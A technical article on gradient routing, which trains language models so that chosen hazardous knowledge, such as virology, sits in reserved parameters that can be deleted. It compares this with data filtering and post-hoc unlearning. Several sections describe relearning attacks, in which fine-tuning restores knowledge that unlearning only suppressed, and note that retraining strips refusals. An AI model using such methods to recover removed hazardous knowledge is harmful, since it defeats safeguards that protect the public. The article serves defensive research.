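# Gradient routing: training a language model so that chosen knowledge can be deleted

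## The problem: removing knowledge from a trained model

Gradient routing is a family of methods for training neural networks in which the developer chooses which parts of the network can learn from each example. Its main use so far is to make knowledge removable. The developer trains only a small reserved part of the network on hazardous material, such as virology papers, trains on everything else as usual, and then deletes the reserved part. The remaining network should behave much like one that was never trained on the hazardous material. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced and named the method.

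Some knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both good and harmful ends. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give the example of vaccine manufacture, which shares much of its know-how with the development of biological weapons. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or run a classifier over its outputs, but both measures leave the knowledge in the model, and attackers keep finding ways around them. Anyone who has a copy of the model can also retrain it until it stops refusing. Researchers are therefore interested in models that lack the knowledge altogether.

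### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters (also called weights). Its input is a stretch of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters until the probabilities fit the training text. The loss measures the misfit. For a text of *T* tokens it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

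$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. The loss is 0.69 when the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 when it gave the right token a probability of one in a hundred.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per parameter, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training computes the gradient on a small batch of text, moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Gradient routing relies on the fact that an example does not change a parameter whose gradient is zero on that example.

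Backpropagation computes the gradient. A forward pass runs the text through the network layer by layer and computes the loss. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse order. At each layer, it starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output and uses the chain rule to compute the derivatives with respect to the layer's parameters and input. It then passes the input's derivative to the previous layer, where it repeats the process. Learning in the early layers therefore depends on derivatives passed back through all the later ones.

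Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes up through the stack, and every block reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. Inside a block, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, while an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. The MLP expands the vector into a larger set of values, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down to the width of the stream. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 254 million parameters with 32 attention heads and 4,096 MLP neurons per block, and reserved one head and 64 neurons in each block for the knowledge they meant to delete. Other schemes reserve extra MLP modules or single entries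 of the residual stream.

### Forget data, retain data and the relearning test

The forget data is the training material whose knowledge should be removable, and the retain data is everything else. In the main language-model experiment of Cloud and colleagues, the forget data was children's stories containing the words "forest", "tree" or "woodland", which made up a fifth of the training set. Shilov and colleagues used the biology articles of English Wikipedia, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. A keyword list or a classifier usually labels the examples, but neither can label every document with certainty. A realistic training set therefore also contains unlabeled data, which is marked as neither kind and includes some forget data that the labels missed.

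Researchers evaluate a removal method by measuring the model's prediction error on held-out data. The error on forget data, called forget loss, should be high after the removal, while the error on retain data, called retain loss, should stay low. Neither measure means much alone, since a model with scrambled weights also has a high forget loss. Researchers usually compare the results with those of a second model trained from scratch without the forget data.

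A high forget loss doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or only hard to reach. To test this, researchers use relearning. They fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training, on a small amount of forget data and measure how fast the forget loss falls. If the removal only suppressed the knowledge, a little training should bring it all back. If the knowledge is gone, the model has to learn it from the new text alone, about as slowly as a model that never had it. The amount of retraining varies a good deal. Cloud and colleagues retrained on 64 stories and recorded the lowest forget loss reached during retraining. Roland and colleagues used 512 sequences per topic, about half a million tokens. Shilov and colleagues instead counted the training steps needed for the forget loss to fall to that of an ordinary model.

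The test needs a baseline. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that the number of steps alone cannot show whether information was hidden or removed, because nobody knows in advance how many steps to expect in either case. A model trained without the forget data provides this baseline, but it requires another training run.

### Data filtering

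The obvious way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave the labeled forget data out of training. Cloud and colleagues call this data filtering a gold standard, which is fair when the labels are good. In the largest open test, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter dropped documents that contained two or more terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". They then attacked the models by fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after training, and the team saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

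Filtering also seems to work better as models grow. Roland and colleagues tested sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that filtered models fell further behind ordinary ones on the excluded subject as size increased. They suspect that small models get most of their skill on any subject from general language patterns, which the remaining text teaches just as well, while larger models learn more that is specific to the subject. They did only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and every document in that experiment was correctly labeled.

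The weak point of data filtering is that it needs correct labels. Pretraining sets hold hundreds of millions of documents, so developers must label them with keyword lists and small classifiers, which take little compute. With these methods, catching more of the dangerous text means discarding more useful text. O'Brien and colleagues tended to accept discarding more useful text. Their blocklist removed 8.42% of all pretraining documents. They also built a more selective classifier, but Shilov and colleagues report that it has 44% precision at 98% recall, so more than half of what it flags is harmless.

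Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment shows the same choice on a small scale. Their weak filter removed only articles classified as biology, leaving the biology in articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their strict filter removed those neighbouring fields too, which suppressed biology more thoroughly but worsened the model's predictions in those fields.

Even a perfect filter removes the knowledge for every user, including the vaccine researcher. A developer who wants to offer one version without virology, another without cybersecurity and a third with both has to train each one separately. In the five-version setting of Roland and colleagues, filtering took five times as much computation as a single training run. Filtering also cannot prevent a model from using information in the prompt. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues answered questions on biological threats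 well when the prompt included the relevant passage.

### Post-hoc unlearning

Post-hoc unlearning avoids the second training run. The developer trains one model on everything, then fine-tunes it to suppress the unwanted knowledge. The usual baseline is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) first published as CUT in *The WMDP Benchmark*. RMU changes activations, the internal values the network computes while making a prediction. When the text is hazardous, it pushes the activations in chosen layers away from their original values. When the text is harmless, a second term in the loss keeps them close to those of the original model. An adjustable coefficient sets the balance between these two goals.

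Li and colleagues saw an advantage of unlearning over filtering for companies that keep their models on their own servers. Customers may put hazardous knowledge back into such a model by fine-tuning it, and the company can then run unlearning before it serves the fine-tuned model. On their benchmark of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, a proxy for weapons-related knowledge, their method lowered accuracy sharply with little harm to general ability. Neither adversarial prompts nor reading the model's activations recovered the answers.

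Fine-tuning succeeds where those attempts failed. Deeb and Roger designed a version of the relearning test that rules out the possibility that fine-tuning simply teaches the facts again. They took facts that can't be deduced from one another, such as the years of historical events, applied unlearning to all of them, and split them at random into five parts of 157 questions. They then retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth, where correct answers could only come from knowledge still in the weights. They tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The retrained models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

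That figure holds for knowledge from pretraining, which is the kind that matters for hazardous material. For invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, two of the three methods did much better, with recovery below 35%, so tests that use planted facts may make a method look more effective than it is. Deeb and Roger also acknowledge that their test can expose hidden knowledge but can't prove that knowledge is gone, because a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass.

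An attacker may not even need hazardous text to recover the knowledge. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), fine-tuning on ordinary web pages restored the biology scores of models treated with RMU or another unlearning method, in most cases completely within 100 steps. The paper's proposed explanation is that unlearning teaches a model something like a filter over its answers and leaves the information underneath intact. O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar failure when they used Wikipedia text to fine-tune a model protected by circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the model's activations on harmful inputs. The same fine-tuning did not change their models trained on filtered data.

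The clearest side-by-side comparison is again the Wikipedia experiment of Shilov and colleagues, where each step of fine-tuning contained 260,000 tokens of biology:

| Model | Steps to regain ordinary biology loss | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything, then RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The training set held roughly 137 million tokens of biology. The strictly filtered model needed about two thirds as many to catch up, while the model treated with RMU needed less than a tenth as many. These models are small, but the gap is wide and agrees with what the other groups found on larger ones.

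### Choosing the place in advance

If fine-tuning only covers knowledge up, deleting the parameters that hold it is an alternative, but a difficult one because ordinary training does not confine knowledge to particular parameters. The gradient from a virology paper reaches every parameter that influenced the prediction, and what the model learns from it is spread across the network, mixed with general biology and grammar.

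In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tried deleting a concept from small models they had fine-tuned to spot names of people, places and organisations. They ranked all neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, then set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter model, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes over the training data, it rose to 0.915. The concept had moved into earlier layers, often into neurons that had previously responded to something similar.

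The recovery shows that the deletion does little to stop an attacker with suitable data, even with half the neurons gone. It does not prove that knowledge of place names survived, because the retraining used the same data that had originally taught the task. Cloud and colleagues suggest that such deletion methods may fail because it is very hard to find the exact part of a trained network that performs a given task, and they cite the modest success of researchers who have tried to trace such parts.

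With gradient routing, the developer chooses before training which parameters will hold the knowledge to be deleted. Forget data updates only those parameters, so the developer knows what to delete afterward. This article calls them the reserved parameters and all others the general parameters. Ablation means setting the reserved parameters to zero or cutting them out. Gradient routing needs labels, as filtering does, but it has at least two advantages over filtering. First, the reserved parameters tend to learn also from related data that nobody labeled (absorption). Second, the model keeps the knowledge until ablation, so a single training run can serve both trusted virologists and the general public.

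Cloud and colleagues published the idea in October 2024 and tested it on language models of 28 million, 303 million and 0.7 billion parameters, as well as on an image model and a small game-playing agent. In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues introduced a stricter variant, selective gradient masking. They tested it on models of 8 to 64 million parameters trained on English and Spanish stories, and on the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues gave each hazardous subject its own removable module, in models of 26 million to 5 billion parameters. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in that work, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any of its production models. The approach is related to older work on modular networks, which assign components to particular domains or tasks, and on continual learning, where some methods reserve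 a set of weights for each new task so that learning it does not overwrite earlier ones.

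## How a masked backward pass works

Gradient routing changes only the backward pass of training, not the prediction or the loss. As the derivatives pass back through the network, the training code multiplies some of them by a number the developer chose for that kind of example. Where the number is zero, parameters earlier in the network get no update through that point.

### The routed derivative

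Backpropagation treats a network as a graph. Its nodes are the parameters and all the values that the network computes from them, up to the loss. An edge leads from node $v$ to node $u$ if the calculation of $u$ uses $v$ directly, and $u$ is then a child of $v$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $v$ is a sum over the children of $v$. Each term multiplies the loss's sensitivity to the child by the child's sensitivity to $v$. Cloud and colleagues define a routed derivative by putting a weight $\alpha$ into each term. With $\delta_i(v)$ standing for the routed derivative of the loss on training example $i$ with respect to $v$, the definition is:

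$$\delta_i(v) = \sum_{u\ \text{a child of}\ v} \alpha_i(v,u)\;\delta_i(u)\;\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here $\alpha_i(v,u)$ is the weight of the edge from $v$ to $u$ for that example. The calculation starts at the loss, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works backward. Each node's routed derivative depends on those of its children, so a weight close to the output affects everything before it. Expanded, the routed derivative is a sum over all paths from $v$ to the loss, with each path's term multiplied by the weights along it. A parameter therefore stops learning from an example only if every path from it to the loss contains an edge with weight zero.

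If all the weights are 1, the formula gives ordinary backpropagation. A weight of 0 blocks the signal on that edge. A weight of 0.3 lets through 30% of the signal, so the example has a weaker influence on the parameters behind the edge. A negative weight reverses the signal's sign, so gradient descent pushes those parameters toward a higher loss on this example. Cloud and colleagues used negative weights in their main language-model experiment.

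The mask weights apply only in the backward pass. The forward pass uses every parameter, including the reserved ones, regardless of the text's label. Older modular designs such as DEMix instead give each subject its own MLP and run only that MLP on the subject's text. Because gradient routing keeps the reserved parameters active in every forward pass, ablation removes values that were present throughout the general parameters' training.

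A training step that uses the routed derivative may not lower the loss. If the mask only sets the gradients of certain parameters to zero, the step still goes downhill, because it is the ordinary step with some coordinates left out. If the mask blocks signals in the middle of the network, a parameter may receive only some of the terms in its derivative, and the sum of those terms can have the opposite sign to the full derivative.

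In principle, the definition needs a separate weight for each edge and each example, which would take an enormous amount of memory. Cloud and colleagues avoid this by giving all examples with the same label the same weights, and by masking only a few places in the network. Masking a hidden layer then takes one multiplication per entry, a negligible amount of computation next to the matrix multiplications in the same layer.

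### The implementation

PyTorch, a widely used software library for training neural networks, has a function `detach()` that returns a value unchanged but stops backpropagation from going through it. Cloud and colleagues use it to put a mask on the output of each layer. With shorter variable names, their code comes to this:

```python
def forward(self, x, masks):
    for layer, m in zip(self.layers, masks):
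        h = layer(x)
        x = m * h + (1 - m) * h.detach()
    return x
```

The fourth line adds two terms whose values sum to `h` for any `m`, so the forward pass does not change. In the backward pass, the second term contributes nothing, so the derivative of the line with respect to `h` is `m`. The same line can therefore block, weaken or reverse a signal, depending on `m`. The mask has an entry for every example, so forget data and retain data can share a batch but receive different masks.

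A zero in the mask at one entry of `h` stops the gradient from reaching the parameters that produced that entry, along with any earlier parameters that affect the loss only through it. The next layer's parameters that use the entry still receive gradient. The layers in this code form a simple chain, but in a transformer the residual stream also carries information past each block. Earlier blocks can therefore still learn from the example through the stream when the MLP neurons of one block are masked.

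### A worked example

A network with two neurons is enough to show the difference between masking activations and masking parameters. Let the input be $x = 1$ and the neurons $h_1 = v_1 x$ and $h_2 = v_2 x$, with output

$$y = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2$$

and with $v_1 = v_2 = 0.5$ and $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. Each neuron has the value 0.5, so the output is 1. If the target is 2, half the squared error is $\tfrac12(1-2)^2 = 0.5$, and the derivative of this loss with respect to $y$ is $y - 2 = -1$.

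The gradient of each $w$ is this $-1$ times the value of its neuron, or $-0.5$. The gradient of each $v$ is $-1$ times $w$ times $x$, or $-1$. Now suppose that $h_1$ is the reserved neuron, $h_2$ is a general one, and the example is forget data. Activation-gradient masking stops the backward signal at $h_2$. The gradient of $v_2$ becomes 0, because $v_2$ affects the loss only through $h_2$. The gradient of $w_2$ remains $-0.5$, because it depends only on the signal at $y$ and the value of $h_2$, which the mask doesn't change. Parameter-gradient masking computes all four gradients normally and then sets those of $v_2$ and $w_2$ to zero.

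The table shows the effect of one step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. The last column is the output after ablating the reserved neuron, which leaves only $w_2 h_2$. Before the step, this output would have been 0.5.

| Training step | Gradient of $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | New output | Output after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
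| Signal stopped at $h_2$ | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.155 | 0.525 |
| $v_2$ and $w_2$ masked | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.13 | 0.5 |

With the activation mask, the general part of the network has moved a little toward the forget target. In a transformer's MLP, the $v$'s correspond to the weights that expand the residual stream into neurons, and the $w$'s to the weights that project the neurons back down. Shilov and colleagues point out that, under activation masks, forget data can still update these down-projections, both in the MLP and in the attention heads.

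They also object that activation masks disturb the training of other parameters. Suppose $x$ is the output of an earlier layer. In ordinary training, the derivative of the loss with respect to $x$ is $-0.5$ through each neuron, or $-1$ in total. Stopping the gradient at $h_2$ halves the total, so the earlier layer learns as if only one neuron existed. Parameter masking leaves the total at $-1$. Shilov and colleagues measured how much their scheme gains by masking parameters.

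Both kinds of mask fit the general definition because parameters are nodes of the graph too. Stopping the signal at $h_2$ puts a zero on the edge from $h_2$ to the output, while parameter masking puts zeros on the edges that leave $v_2$ and $w_2$. Parameter masking is difficult when a batch mixes labels. Activations are separate for each example, but the gradient of a parameter is a sum over the batch, and the forget examples' share can't be removed from it afterward. The simplest solution is to fill each batch with data of one label, as Roland and colleagues do.

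### Choosing the masks

The developer has to decide which data to route, to which parts of the network, and how strictly. Cloud and colleagues compare this to choosing a network architecture. They advise relying on intuition and small preliminary experiments, and considering whether the reserved region is large enough for its share of the data. They also warn that if the network does not naturally keep two kinds of data apart, separating them may take strong regularization, meaning extra penalties in the loss.

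Labels can apply to single tokens or to whole documents. Cloud and colleagues routed only the positions where the next word was "California" in one experiment, and 20 tokens related to virology, among them "virus", "PCR" and "cell", in another. Token labels are easy to make, but they don't depend on context. The word "cell" also occurs in texts about prisons, and a paragraph on growing a pathogen may contain long stretches with none of the 20 tokens. Cloud and colleagues expect that some problems will need masks that depend on whole sequences. Shilov and colleagues labeled entire Wikipedia articles, and Roland and colleagues labeled entire collections of documents. With document labels, every common word in a forget document also trains only the reserved parameters.

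In transformers, a token mask on activations does not exactly isolate the loss on one word, because attention moves information between positions. The loss on a later word also sends derivatives back through the masked position, and the loss on the routed word can reach earlier positions that have no mask.

The next choice is where to apply the mask. To remove knowledge, Cloud and colleagues routed to MLP neurons, because earlier research had found evidence that models store facts there. They also tried attention heads, but ablating those did much more damage to performance on retain data. They masked only some of the layers. The model trained on children's stories had 64 extra neurons in each of the first five of its eight layers, and the larger virology model had 80 reserved neurons in each of its first eight layers. For "California", they masked the residual stream in layers 6 to 18 of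 a 20-layer model, leaving only one entry unmasked.

Shilov and colleagues masked every block, with one exception. In their experiment with English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the forget data, they let both languages update the embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens at the input) because Spanish has many tokens that English lacks.

Masks can also be soft, with weights between 0 and 1. In the children's stories, "tree" occurred about 100 times per 10,000 tokens of forget data and never in the retain data, so Cloud and colleagues routed it fully, with a mask weight of 0. "Bird" occurred 73 times per 10,000 tokens in the forget data and 19 times in the retain data, and its weight was 0.585. "Water" was more common in the retain data, and its weight was 0.993, almost the same as no mask. Such weights let the whole network learn from ordinary words in a forget story nearly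 as usual. Roland and colleagues get a similar effect by randomly skipping updates to the general parameters on batches of hazardous text. The probability of an update was 0.5 in their main experiment, so those parameters learned from about half of the hazardous text.

### Zero gradients and the optimizer

A zero gradient is sure to keep a parameter still only under plain gradient descent. Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, whose steps also depend on earlier gradients. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of a parameter $\theta$ at step $t$. AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient, called momentum, and another of its square:

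$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad s_t = \beta_2 s_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat s_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\theta_t$$

The hats mark a correction that matters mainly in the first steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026), a study of unusually large activations in transformers, splits an AdamW step into the contribution of the stored averages, the contribution of the new gradient, and the weight decay. A mask that sets $g_t$ to zero removes only the new gradient's contribution.

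The stored part can be large. Suppose a parameter has had the same gradient for a long time, and a mask now sets that gradient to zero for one step. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the momentum falls by a tenth and the average of the squared gradients hardly changes, so the parameter still moves about 90% as far as before. On the tenth masked step in a row, it moves about 35% as far. *ANCORA* (2026) describes this drift in reinforcement learning, where in one setting about 97% of the groups of samples gave no gradient, and estimates that the momentum lasts about ten steps.

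This drift does not by itself carry forget knowledge into the general parameters. If a mask has blocked every forget gradient, their momentum consists only of gradients from other data, so the drift is a delayed effect of that data. The drift does change how fast parameters learn. If a reserved parameter receives a steady gradient on one batch in 25 and zero on the rest, its momentum is on average 1/25 of the gradient, but the square root of $s_t$ is 1/5 of it, so the parameter moves about a fifth of a full step per batch. If it took a full step on its own batches and stood still otherwise, it would average only 1/25 of a full step per batch.

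For the same reason, a soft mask works differently under Adam than under plain gradient descent. Cloud and colleagues note that masking the edges that leave the parameters amounts to choosing a separate learning rate for each parameter and each example. This is exactly true for gradient descent, but Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient, so a weight of 0.3 on every example would cancel out almost completely. Under Adam, a soft weight only reduces an example's influence relative to the other examples that train the same parameter.

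Weight decay matters most for parameters that the developer wants to keep completely fixed. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes adding tokens for Indian languages to an existing model and trying to protect the old tokens' weights by setting their gradients to zero. AdamW's weight decay still shifted these weights by about 4% over 8,000 iterations, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 79% in the original model to 34%. The developers then saved the protected weights before each step and restored them afterward.

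The effect of weight decay also depends on how the optimizer applies it. *Spec2Weights* (2026) considers a weight whose gradient is zero throughout training. AdamW shrinks it by a fixed proportion at each step. An older form of Adam adds the decay to the gradient before dividing by the gradient's typical size, so the weight moves by about the full learning rate at every step, however small the weight is. Cloud and colleagues write that any gradient-based optimizer can use the routed gradients. They report using Adam with weight decay for their digit and story models, and AdamW for the model trained on "California". The general parameters in these experiments also learn from retain data, often in the same batch, so their gradients are rarely zero for long and this drift should matter much less.

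The problem matters most for parameter masking with batches of a single label. Software can avoid it by treating a masked gradient as missing instead of zero. In the training setup of *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026), which concerns models made of many specialised modules, a parameter without a gradient keeps its value for that step and its step counter does not advance. Roland and colleagues, following Shilov and colleagues, give each set of parameters its own AdamW optimizer, which makes it easy to skip one set's update.

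### The split autoencoder

Even an exact mask controls only which examples train a part of the network. Cloud and colleagues tested whether this also controls what information that part contains, using MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each image into a list of 32 numbers, the encoding, and a decoder reconstructs the image from it. They wanted the top 16 numbers to represent only the digits 0–4 and the bottom 16 only the digits 5–9.

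In the experiment on images of digits, the mask applied only to the encoder's output. For an image of a 3, the gradient of the reconstruction error went back through only the top half of the encoding, and for an image of a 7, through only the bottom half. The decoder used all 32 numbers in the encoding and learned from all the digits.

To find out where the information was, they trained two more decoders, which they call certificates, without changing the encoder. Each certificate saw only one half of the encoding and was trained to reconstruct all ten digits from it. If the certificate for the bottom half cannot learn to draw a 3, the bottom half presumably contains little information about that 3. The test is demanding because the certificate can use any trace of the digit that a three-layer network can detect.

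The loss included two penalties besides the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + 0.003\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{L1}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{correlation}}$$

The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values in the encoding, and it pushes those values toward zero. The correlation penalty discourages the two halves from varying together. With routing and both penalties, the certificate for the bottom half had an average pixel error of 0.08 on digits 5–9 and 0.32 on digits 0–4. For digits 0–4, it drew nearly the same image every time.

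Cloud and colleagues then varied the training. These are the errors of the bottom-half certificate, averaged over 20 runs:

| Training of the autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, L1 penalty only | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing, no penalties, separate decoders | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No routing, both penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
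| No routing, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Trained on 5–9 only, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Trained on 5–9 only, L1 penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The fourth row shows most clearly that masking alone does not necessarily localize anything. That experiment used one decoder for the digits 0–4, another for 5–9, and no penalties. The reconstruction error on images of 0–4 never trained the bottom half of the encoding. The certificate could still reconstruct these digits from the bottom half with an error of 0.09, almost as well as it reconstructed 5–9.

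The likely reason is that handwritten digits share many features, so an encoder that has learned to describe the strokes of a 5 or an 8 can also describe those of a 3. The mask keeps images of 3s from changing the bottom half, but the bottom half still computes something from a 3 when it goes through the network. The same thing happened without routing when Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder only on the digits 5–9, which is data filtering with perfect labels. The certificate reconstructed the missing digits with an error of 0.08.

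With a single decoder and no penalties, routing failed in a different way, as the certificate did badly on all digits, including those the bottom half should have represented. The penalties alone did not produce a split either, since the error without routing was 0.13 on both groups.

The combination works because the mask applies only to the reconstruction error. For an image of a 3, the bottom half receives no gradient from that error, but the L1 penalty still pushes its values toward zero. Nothing opposes the penalty, so the network learns to keep the bottom half near zero for such images. The last row of the table supports this explanation. When the autoencoder trained only on 5–9, a weaker L1 penalty of 0.001 also kept the digits 0–4 out.

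Unlike filtering, routing let the same autoencoder learn to reconstruct all ten digits. Routing also worked to some extent with weaker separation. In one variant, Cloud and colleagues let all the digits train the bottom half, restricted only 5–9 to it, and raised the L1 penalty there to 0.02. The certificate's errors were 0.23 on 0–4 and 0.13 on 5–9.

Other ways of dividing the digits gave similar numbers, though the certificates' drawings looked less clearly different. Cloud and colleagues also split the encoding into ten parts. A follow-up post by a member of the team, *creating interpretable latent spaces with gradient routing*, describes an autoencoder whose encoding has just ten numbers, one for each digit, so a user can create digits by moving ten sliders. Cloud and colleagues call the separation of digits "unnatural" and say it needs a specific setup and heavy regularization.

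Cloud and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used a ResNet, a standard image classifier, with 34 layers, and routed the first 50 classes to one half of its final feature channels and the other 50 to the other half. With an L1 penalty, the information about the classes separated clearly, but the full classifier was significantly less accurate than a model trained without routing or penalty. Further tests, which they describe as cursory, suggested that routing caused both the separation and the loss of accuracy, while the penalty only strengthened the separation. The penalty was therefore less essential here than with the digits. Accuracy may have fallen because the network can no longer use all the images together to learn features that many classes share, such as edge detectors.

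Routing at a middle layer of the ResNet also worked, but only after Cloud and colleagues added a convolutional layer at the start of the decoders. This layer was needed to interrupt the ResNet's residual connections, which carry values past its layers much like a transformer's residual stream.

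## Expand, route, ablate: the first scheme for language models

The autoencoder and the image classifier kept all their parts after training. Removing knowledge from a language model is harder, because the model must still write well after losing a part. Cloud and colleagues developed a three-step procedure for this called Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA). They tested it mainly on a 28-million-parameter model that writes children's stories and is small enough to train dozens of times, and then on a 0.7-billion-parameter model trained on web text.

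### The three steps

The story model is a transformer with eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. It is trained for one pass over 400,000 stories written by another language model, which takes 5,000 steps with batches of 80. The forget data is the stories about trees and forests described earlier. In one of them, a storm breaks a cherry tree and a kind man repairs it with wood and a rope.

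The Expand step adds 64 neurons with random weights to the MLP in each of the first five layers. These 320 neurons and the weights into and out of them are the reserved parameters.

In the Route step, the model trains on all the stories. Retain stories update the whole network, including the new neurons. On forget stories, a mask weakens or reverses the backward signal at the outputs of the original MLP neurons in the first five layers, while the new neurons receive the full signal. The attention heads and the MLPs of the last three layers have no masks, so much of the general network can still learn from forget stories. The loss also includes an L1 penalty on the MLP activations of the first five layers, but its weight of 0.0001 is too small to measurably affect the loss.

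The Ablate step deletes the 320 new neurons, which makes the model worse on all kinds of text. To repair it, Cloud and colleagues briefly train it on only 64 randomly chosen retain stories and keep the weights from the step with the lowest loss on those stories. That step is usually one of the first two.

### How strongly to mask each word

For a word that occurs only in forget stories, the mask multiplies the signal through the original neurons by −0.75, which reverses it.

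In the two-neuron network described earlier, stopping the signal at the general neuron $h_2$ left its input weight $v_2$ at 0.5. A multiplier of −0.75 instead turns the gradient of $v_2$ from −1 into 0.75, so one training step lowers $v_2$ to 0.425. The output weight $w_2$ again rises to 1.05. The output after ablation is then 0.446, further from the target of 2 than the 0.5 before the step. The output of the whole network still rises, from 1 to 1.076, because the reserved neuron learns as usual.

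Most words in a forget story have nothing to do with trees, and treating them all this way would deprive the general parameters of a fifth of the training text. Cloud and colleagues therefore give each token its own mask, a mixture of the −0.75 mask and one that changes nothing. A weight $w$ between 0 and 1 sets the proportions, and the multiplier on the original neurons is

$$\alpha = w\cdot 1 + (1-w)\cdot(-0.75) = 1.75\,w - 0.75$$

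The weight $w$ depends on how often the token occurs in forget stories compared with retain stories, with a bias toward treating it as a retain word. In the earlier examples, $w$ was 0 for "tree" and 0.585 for "bird". The table shows how much signal reaches the original neurons for a few tokens, with frequencies given per 10,000 tokens.

| Token | Frequency in forget stories | Frequency in retain stories | Weight $w$ | Multiplier $\alpha$ |
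|---|---|---|---|---|
| tree | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.000 | −0.75 |
| bird | 73.1 | 18.7 | 0.585 | 0.27 |
| flew | 10.3 | 3.6 | 0.810 | 0.67 |
| find | 19.9 | 9.3 | 0.912 | 0.85 |
| mom | 23.4 | 38.2 | 0.993 | 0.99 |
| fish | 1.5 | 6.7 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

The multiplier is negative only for weights below about 0.43. Of the 20 common tokens whose weights the paper lists, only "tree" has a weight that low. Differences in frequency also affect the weights of words that have no obvious connection to the subject. For example, the name "Bob" is about twice as common in forget stories as in the others, so it gets a weight of 0.901.

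### Results when every forget story has a label

Cloud and colleagues compared ERA with an ordinary model trained on all the stories and with several removal methods. For data filtering, they trained a model from scratch on only the retain stories. For post-hoc unlearning, they applied RMU to the ordinary model for 500 steps, changing only the output weights of the MLPs in the first six layers. They also applied RMU to a finished ERA model. Another baseline, the modular design DEMix, is mainly relevant to absorption.

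The forget loss averaged 1.47 for the ordinary model and 1.91 for the ERA model over 60 runs. The ordinary model therefore typically gave the correct next token in a forget story a probability of about 23%, compared with 15% for the ERA model.

For the relearning test, they fine-tuned the models on 4, 16 or 64 forget stories for 40 steps and recorded the lowest forget loss reached, as if the attacker had stopped at the best possible step. The ERA model was almost as hard to retrain as the filtered model. The model treated with RMU regained its performance after training on fewer stories than a single training batch contains. Applying RMU after ERA led to a higher forget loss after retraining than ERA alone did.

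ERA beat filtering only when some of the forget stories were unlabeled. When all of them were labeled, ERA had almost no room to improve on filtering.

The test is also mild. Stories are cut off at 256 tokens, so 64 of them contain at most about 16,000 tokens, whereas the attacks on filtered models described earlier used up to 305 million. Resistance to 64 stories shows that the knowledge is not as easy to recover as it is after RMU, but it is only weak evidence that the model would resist an attacker with a large collection of text.

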